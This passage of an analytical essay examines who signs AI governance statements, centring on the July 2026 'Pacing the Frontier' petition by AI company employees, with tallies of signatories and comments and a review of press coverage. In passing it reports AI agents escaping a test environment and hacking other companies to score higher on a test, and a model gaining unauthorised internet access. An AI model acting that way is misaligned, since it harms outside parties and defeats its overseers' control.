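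Anthropic's proposals also serve its own interests. Chip controls and action against distillation would slow its Chinese competitors, and the testing requirement would apply to open models that compete with Anthropic's. Amodei bases his case for these measures on national security, and it deserves an answer on those terms, but readers should weigh his interest as they would Nvidia's.

Readers could learn far more from Anthropic's position paper than from its signature or silence, including which arguments the company accepted, which it rejected and what it wanted instead. When Britain refused to sign the statement in Paris, it gave a much less detailed explanation, naming two gaps in the text without saying what would have filled them.

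The approach has drawbacks. Anthropic took three days to publish the paper, and in the meantime other people offered explanations for its absence. It also relied on its fame, since reporters covered the paper within a day but would not have done so for a small charity. Even a detailed paper could not fully replace a signature. Axios described Anthropic as a holdout in the same article that summarised its agreement with much of the letter.

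A company can publish its own position and also sign a joint letter. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* lists other proposals from the same month, including one by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for an industry-funded body to test models and one by Meta's Mark Zuckerberg for spreading powerful AI widely. Google and Meta also signed the open-weights letter.

### Comparing the four cases

| Text | Precision | Cost of compliance | Benefit to the signer | Notable decisions |
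|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris statement | Low | Very low | Goodwill and a say in later talks | UK and US refused |
| New Delhi declaration, for comparison | Low | Almost none | Goodwill | UK and US endorsed |
| EU code | High | High, but the AI Act imposes most of it anyway | An easier way to show compliance, and probably less scrutiny | Meta refused; xAI signed one chapter |
| Red Lines | High on the deadline, low on the limits | None now, possibly high for AI developers if a treaty follows | Progress towards a treaty the signer wants | Nonprofits joined; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not |
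| Open-weights letter | Mostly low | None | Fewer restrictions on models that many signers use or supply | OpenAI and Google signed late; Anthropic published its own position |

A text's precision explains very little about who signs it. The general texts attracted dozens of governments and hundreds of companies, while Meta declined to sign the detailed EU code and xAI signed only one of its three chapters. But eleven of the 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, also signed the open-weights letter, so they have no general policy of avoiding either kind of text.

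The burden of compliance is a slightly better explanation, but if it were the only factor, AI companies would have avoided the EU code and signed the Red Lines petition. Most of the frontier companies did the reverse. Refusing the code would not have freed them from the AI Act, so the relevant burden was only the difference between complying through the code and complying in some other way. Signing the petition would have required nothing of them at the time, but it would have meant supporting limits on their own business.

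The best explanation is therefore the net benefit to the signer, counting any burden that signing adds now or would add if the text achieved its aim. The United States rejected a text that favoured international governance and accepted one that didn't. Nonprofits supported a treaty that would restrict other people. Companies that wanted cheap models, or sold the chips to run them, supported open weights. None of the organisations on the Red Lines list signed either the open-weights letter or the EU code, as one would expect if the three texts served different interests.

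This explanation is also suspiciously easy to apply, because an interest identified after the decision can fit almost any outcome. If OpenAI and Google had refused to sign the open-weights letter, people would have said they were protecting their closed models. Since they signed, people point to their reputations and their fear of government control. A fairer test would be to write down each organisation's interests before a statement appears, predict whether it will sign, and then count the wrong predictions. This test would probably have failed to predict Z.ai's support for red lines.

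Four cases, or five with New Delhi, are also a very small sample, and they are not independent. The same few companies appear in three of them, and the Trump administration's policies affected at least three. The texts are well known partly because somebody important refused to sign them, so refusals are overrepresented among them. The cases also mix governments, companies and charities, which make decisions differently.

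Many organisations signed vague texts without hesitating, so organisations don't avoid vague texts as a rule. Vagueness may still have put some off. A university or professional society that quietly declined the Red Lines petition because it was too unclear would not appear on any list, and the organisers haven't published the names of those they asked.

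## A worked case: the "Pacing the Frontier" statement of July 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios. One week later, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". The statement is useful to check from start to finish because both chief scientists and anonymous engineers signed it, 70 signatories explained themselves in public on the first day, and the four largest employers each responded differently.

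### The request

Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organised the petition, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*. In the statement on the *Pacing the Frontier* website, which takes less than a minute to read, the signatories say that the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, with AI systems designing and training their own successors. They see "a real risk" that progress would then be too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They say society may need more time, but competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has a way to slow everyone down together.

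"Pacing the Frontier" asks only that the US government support international work on "technical and governance tools", so that somebody could "deliberately pace" the most advanced AI development once it is automated. Technical tools would presumably include ways for outsiders to check whether a company or country has slowed down. Governance tools would include rules on who may order a slowdown and on what evidence.

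The signatories wanted governments to develop a way to slow AI development, but did not say when or whether to use it. A person could therefore sign while believing that AI development should slow down tomorrow, in five years or probably never. But signatories would contradict themselves if they opposed all international work on slowing AI, or if they thought companies should settle the matter without governments. The statement commits them to more than the extinction-risk sentence did, but to much less than the pause letter did.

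### Ambiguity on purpose

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute criticised the petition clause by clause, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz answered him. Soares called the text "decent by the standards of 2024" but too soft. He disliked the opening, which describes a better future with AI as possible but "not guaranteed". He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, somebody would close it, and the engineers wouldn't begin a joint statement by praising what it could do for commuters.

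Soares's most serious complaint was about the phrase "address emerging risks". Readers may think the risks are today's problem of models breaking out of test environments, while some signatories mean that future AI could wipe out humanity. He would have written that society may need "the option to stop" before automated research runs out of control. He also called "pace" a weasel word.

Mowshowitz agreed that the clause about risks is "maximally ambiguous on purpose" and thought the drafters were right to leave it that way. He preferred Soares's version, but expected that many people would not have signed a statement with the word "stop" in it. He also praised the choice of "pace" over "pause" or "shutdown". Soares saw the reference to "work already underway" on monitoring new models as an attempt to look in control. Mowshowitz read it as a pitch to the White House, which would find it easier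 to extend an existing policy than to start one.

The signatories' remarks support Mowshowitz's guess about the numbers. Vie McCoy of OpenAI, who called this the first such letter to seem reasonable, also wrote "I'm not in favor of stopping". Dean Ball, who had objected to the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence, signed this time. He didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. Ball had joined OpenAI by then, which may have influenced him, but opposing a ban is consistent with wanting a plan for a slowdown.

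The petition's vagueness about the danger probably does little harm, because people with different fears can want the same way to slow AI. The vagueness of "pace" matters more. A system for delaying a new model by three months needs different inspections, powers and treaties from one for stopping AI development indefinitely, and the petition doesn't help the US government choose between them. Other people soon supplied their own meanings. Congressman Ted Lieu connected the petition with a proposed "kill-switch" bill for AI (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), although signing the petition didn't mean agreeing to the bill.

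### Counting the signatories

A copy of the list saved on 28 July has 1,134 signatories, 867 named and 267 anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The other 18 worked elsewhere, for example at Microsoft, Amazon and the start-up Thinking Machines.

The website showed 1,171 signatories the next day, Notebookcheck found 1,293 on the morning of 30 July, and Willison found 1,324 on 2 August. About 86% of the August total was already there on the first day, so the organisers had gathered most of the names before they published anything. The later growth is weak evidence of how staff reacted to the news coverage.

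Just under a quarter of the signatories on the first day were anonymous, compared with about half for "We Will Not Be Divided" at one point in February. Unlike that letter, the July statement criticised no employer, and Anthropic's chief executive had signed it, so employees there had less to fear. Some of the names also need careful reading. One entry is "Roon", the online name of a member of OpenAI's technical staff. Roon later wrote that the form had contained a real name, but the organisers "decided it's cooler" to print the pseudonym.

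Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, tried to work out what share of each company's staff had signed. On the evening of 28 July he searched the website for each company's name and took headcounts from LinkedIn. thezvi reproduces his results, which were 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for "Google / DeepMind".

Trask calculated the Google figure by dividing 199 signatories by 10,219 people. That denominator looks like an estimate for Google DeepMind alone, and Mowshowitz read it that way, but the signatories include anyone who gave Google as their employer, such as a security officer who works with Google Cloud's media customers. Alphabet as a whole had 187,103 employees in mid-2025, and dividing by that number would make the result about 18 times smaller.

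| Company | Signatories | Staff, by Trask's count | Share | Share using all of Alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Google | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% | 0.11% |
| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% | 0.54% |

By Trask's figures, an Anthropic employee was about five times as likely to sign as a Google employee. If all of Alphabet is included, the ratio rises to about 90. It is almost the same with the rounder figure Axios used in February, nearly 200,000 employees.

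The whole company is the better denominator for this list, because the organisers accepted signatures from recruiters, salespeople and lawyers as well as researchers. But the 0.11% mostly reflects how many people at Google work on other things. The share of Google DeepMind's staff who signed would be the most useful number, but nobody can calculate it from the list because most entries say only "Google". The division's size is also uncertain. In 2024, 200 signers of an earlier letter made up about 5% of it, which implies roughly 4,000 people. LinkedIn's figure is more than twice that, so either the division has grown that much since then or the figure includes people who don't belong to it.

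LinkedIn also relies on people to describe their own jobs, and some former employees never update their profiles. Searching a page for "Anthropic" would count one entry twice, because it reads "The Anthropic Institute, Anthropic". These errors are small compared with the effect of choosing a different denominator. As with "We Will Not Be Divided", none of the percentages measures agreement.

### What the comments support

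The 70 comments on the copied list show more about the signatories' opinions than the percentages do. They fall into four groups. A comment counts as a reservation if the signatory names a harm that slowing AI might do, sets a limit or condition on slowing, or distrusts those who would run it. Of the remaining comments, one counts as support for slowing now if the signatory says, without an "if" or a "may", that they want a slower pace now or very soon. One counts as support only for having the option to slow down if the signatory backs pacing or a way to slow down, or expects to need more time later. The rest take no clear position on pace.

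| Position | Comments | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down now | 10 | "There is nothing to lose from collectively slowing down." (Luke Bennett, Anthropic) |
| Option only | 18 | "important to have the option to slow down in case we need it" (Jeremy Hadfield, Anthropic) |
| Reservations | 9 | "could do more harm than good if done without proper care" (Danny Sawyer, Google) |
| No clear position | 33 | "Think of all we love" (Ali Egal, Anthropic) |

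Almost half of the commenters warned about AI or called for cooperation without addressing the question the petition is about. Of the 37 who did address it, 27 did not ask for a slowdown now. Joe Carlsmith of Anthropic only linked to an essay, which the tally leaves out.

Another reader would sort some of these comments differently. Only four of the ten in the first group use a word like "slow" or "slowdown". The other six writers ask for time or complain about the speed. Max Kaufmann of Anthropic, for example, wrote that things were "going too fast". A generous reader might add three more comments to the group, including one by Teddy Lee, also of Anthropic, that reads in full "Seat belts and speed limits save lives". The hardest to place was by Grace Atwood, another Anthropic employee. She wanted the industry to "slow down" but explained that this meant moving effort into safety research,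 not doing research more slowly. Her comment counts as a reservation because it limits what slowing down should involve. Depending on how these comments are sorted, between about four and thirteen of the 70 support slowing now.

The nine reservations have little in common. Dawn Song of Meta called deliberate pacing "heavy-handed and potentially extreme", though she wanted the tools ready before a crisis. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines worried that many proposals for a pause would put control of AI into a few hands. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced. Lauren Deason of Meta shared Soares's complaint and asked for much more clarity about what "pace" means, but she signed anyway.

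Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). That fairly describes most of those who gave a view, but it is wrong about Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive.

Only about 6% of the signatories had commented, and they weren't typical of the list. Meta employees left 14 comments from 62 signatures (23%), while Anthropic employees left 22 from 533 (4%). People with an unusual view also have more reason to comment than those who agree with every line. The tally is good evidence that signatories disagreed about slowing down now, but it doesn't show how the other 1,064 would have split.

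### People and companies

Four different relationships between staff and employer appear on this one list.

| Company | Senior people who signed | Chief executive or AI head | The company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark and others | Dario Amodei signed | Endorsed the petition |
| OpenAI | Jakub Pachocki, Mark Chen | Sam Altman did not sign | Backed its aim |
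| Google | Jasjeet Sekhon, Anca Dragan | Demis Hassabis did not sign | No known position |
| Meta | Shengjia Zhao, Dawn Song | Mark Zuckerberg did not sign | Declined to comment |

On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier AI company to call for a globally coordinated way to pause, Axios reported. It had therefore already settled its view when the petition appeared and could endorse it quickly.

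Altman isn't on the 28 July list of signatories, and reports on later signatories name Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever but not him. Yet he was more involved with the petition than most people who signed it. He had discussed pacing with the White House, and by his own account OpenAI researchers helped shape the wording. According to Axios, he wanted governments, not any one company, to hold the tools and make the decisions. It would be wrong to read his missing signature as opposition.

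Meta's chief scientist, Zhao, signed the statement on the same day that Zuckerberg described rival companies' talk about AI as "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Zuckerberg argued that the best safeguard was to make powerful AI widely available, so that a handful of companies and governments couldn't control the future. The Next Web saw this as the clearest split in the industry. The two positions are in tension, because an international brake would give governments some of the control that Zuckerberg feared. But Zhao and Zuckerberg may disagree less than Zhao's signature suggests. In a comment, Zhao asked only that people develop AI with "responsibility and thoughtfulness" and didn't mention slowing down.

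Neither Meta nor Google seems to have taken a company position on the petition. CNN asked both for comment on 29 July. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), the CNN report carried by ABC7, says Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond. No later statement from either company has come to light. Hassabis had published his plan for a testing body two weeks earlier, and Stephanie Chan of Google wrote in her comment that he had publicly supported being able to slow down. Those were his views on related questions, and they don't show what Google thought of the petition.

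The website already describes all the comments as personal, but Chan added that she was signing "in a personal capacity", and Mathieu Lariviere of Meta wrote "I do not speak for the company". Only these two of the 70 included their own disclaimer, and both work for companies that didn't back the petition.

### The companies' exact words

In the statements that thezvi quotes, Anthropic wrote that it supported "this petition". OpenAI wrote that the world may one day need to slow AI progress and that it hoped to contribute to tools for doing so, but it did not mention the petition. Reporters nonetheless wrote that both companies had endorsed it.

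| | Petition | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to pace | "the frontier of automated AI development" | "the rate of AI advancement" | "the frontier of AI development" |
| US government's role | Supports the work | Leads the work | Not mentioned |
| International effort | Requested | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| The company's own part | None | "We hope to contribute" | None |

OpenAI came close to the request but changed it in two places. The petition calls for the US government to support an international effort. OpenAI described work led by the US government, "alongside other labs and the open-source community", and did not mention other countries. The company might well welcome an international effort, and Pachocki and Altman had called for an international body on its blog in June, but its July statement contains no clear promise to support one.

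The phrase "may be so high" makes OpenAI's view of a slowdown conditional, like the petition's. OpenAI could also contribute nothing without breaking a commitment worded as "hope to contribute". A more useful commitment would have named something to deliver, such as engineers, money or access to its data centres for testing the tools.

Anthropic's support was explicit, but the company described a broader aim than the signatories did. They asked for tools to pace automated AI development, meaning AI that builds AI, while Anthropic wrote of AI development in general. In a separate statement to CNN, Anthropic welcomed agreement on tools to pace development, "including the ability to slow it", so it evidently understands pacing to include slowing down. This doesn't establish what pacing meant to the 600 or so first-day signatories who worked elsewhere, such as Deason, who was still asking what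 the word meant.

### Headlines

A headline on a staff petition has to state correctly who is asking and for what. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) described the request accurately, though many of the signatories aren't researchers. The Next Web's headline, about insiders who want "a way to slow AI down", gets both right.

Other outlets left out the tools when they summarized the request. ABC7's headline describes employees as "calling for a slowdown", and the article's first sentence describes them as urging the government to slow AI development, though the next paragraph gives the actual request. Euronews' *The people building AI now want governments to slow down* (2026) also presented the request as one for a slowdown. Washenko (2026), in *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*, described it as a request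 for regulation. Some of the tools might be regulations, but neither an agreed method for verifying how much computing power a company uses nor funding for research on such a method is a regulation.

SmarterX's *OpenAI, Meta, Google and More Just Asked Washington to Slow AI Down* is the least accurate headline. It attributes the request to the companies, while the article correctly credits more than 1,300 employees. Meta had declined to comment and Google had said nothing, so neither had taken the position the headline gives them. Readers who share the article without opening it would pass on only the headline's version.

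News reports can also attribute a comment to the wrong person. Notebookcheck wrote that Sutskever had explained his signature by citing CyberGym and ExploitGym, two tests of whether AI can attack real software. In the list of 28 July, that explanation is in Song's comment, and there is no comment from Sutskever. Notebookcheck most likely confused the two signatories, but its report attributes a Meta executive's reasons to the head of a rival company.

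The organisers could have prevented some of this. A subtitle such as "Employees ask for the means to slow AI, if it becomes necessary" would have given hurried editors something accurate to copy. The website's description, a statement from over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies, identified the signatories but not their request.

### The charge of lobbying

Critics replied on the first day that a petition backed by AI companies was really corporate lobbying. The Next Web summarised this as a complaint about a "moat", meaning that large companies support safety rules because smaller competitors will find them harder to follow. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, also accused the companies of bad faith, writing that they "could just stop" if they were so worried.

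OpenAI had a part in the wording, so the first complaint has some merit. On the first day, 863 of the 1,134 signatories, or 76%, worked for the two companies that went on to back the petition or its aim. Many of them risked little by signing, and those at Anthropic were agreeing with their chief executive. The 253 signatories from Google and Meta are better evidence of independent concern, because their employers offered no similar support.

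Robert O'Callahan, a software engineer at Google, answered the critics in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026). He signed because he agreed with the statement, and he believed everyone he knew who had signed was sincere. He suspected that people look for hidden motives partly because it would be disturbing to accept that the signatories mean it. That may be true of some critics, but it doesn't answer the charge, because engineers can be sincere while their employer supports them for commercial reasons.

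Some signatories shared the critics' worry. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his signature "a bit of a conflicted endorsement" because he opposed regulatory capture, in which companies bend rules to their own advantage, and was wary of what governments might do with AI. Brandon Houghton, also of OpenAI, warned that rules covering only public models would push the most advanced systems out of public view. A lobbying campaign would be unlikely to publish these comments, though it might do so strategically.

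The statement proposes no licence, fee or test, and no other rule that would burden a small company more than a large one. Slowing the most advanced development would restrict Anthropic and OpenAI before it restricted anyone far behind them, although it could also help the two companies by preserving their lead. The moat argument cannot be assessed without a specific proposal about who must do what.

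Sinofsky's point is simpler, and several signatories tried to answer it. McCoy wrote that the petition asked the government for something the companies couldn't do by themselves. Geoff Penington of OpenAI and Chan mentioned competition law, but competition law doesn't stop one company from slowing down alone. The better answer is that a company that slowed down alone would give up its position while its rivals carried on, so the danger would remain. John Schulman of Thinking Machines accepted part of the criticism, writing that companies should start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the US government gets involved.

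The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down. O'Callahan thought this problem difficult but not hopeless, because AI threatens China too and because China's leading companies publish their models, so outsiders would notice if they stopped. His second reason is weak, because a company could keep publishing older models while it trained much stronger ones in secret. The requested tools would have to detect this kind of secret training.

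### From August to December

Two commenters on thezvi's post disagreed about whether employees should address the government. One thought that staff letters work when they put pressure on managers, and expected Washington to ignore this one. The other, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, wrote that policymakers are aware of how little they know, so credible public signals help them justify acting.

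The clearest changes in the following months were at OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both taken steps to pause training by 9 September. Fortune (2026) attributes these steps partly to growing concern among staff. The hacking incident is at least as likely a cause. Within a day of the petition's release, Altman had already said that the incident forced OpenAI to pause training.

OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The eleven-day pause partly supports Sinofsky, since it shows that a leading company can stop its most advanced training on its own. But OpenAI stopped to fix a security problem and then resumed. That is much easier than slowing down for months while competitors catch up, which is what the petition was about.

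In September Amodei went further than the petition. In an essay, he urged AI companies to slow frontier development, and major developers backed him, White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. His proposals included placing independent evaluators inside the companies and coordinating safety standards among developers and governments, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*.

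The essay's title, "We Must Pace the Frontier", was close to the petition's, and the FAS page uses "pacing the frontier" as the name for what Amodei wanted. But the petition had asked for the means to slow AI, while Amodei was now asking companies to slow it. Hadfield, who works for Amodei, had signed the petition in July while writing that he didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. He may have changed his mind by September, but his signature isn't evidence that he had. Anyone who cites the 1,324 signatures in support of the essay is applying them to a text other than the one people signed.

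In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* made more specific proposals, including American legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading companies and let the government block risky training. It also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. It still opposed a general pause.

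The wait is the closest that either endorsing company's leader has come to saying what "pace" would mean in practice. It applies directly to AI that builds AI, which was the signatories' main concern, and an inspector could check whether a company had complied. But the signatories had requested an international effort, and a national law would do nothing by itself about a Chinese company that didn't wait.

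Axios reported in December, in *AI leaders beg*, that the White House adviser David Sacks had called the November plan "regulatory capture". That charge is easier to assess now than in July. A 90-day wait would burden Anthropic at least as much as a smaller rival, because it would apply only to companies whose models are strong enough to help build their successors. Mandatory testing is more open to the criticism, since a company with thousands of employees can absorb the cost more easily than a start-up. Whether the charge is fair depends largely on how capable a model would have to be before the law applied to its developer.
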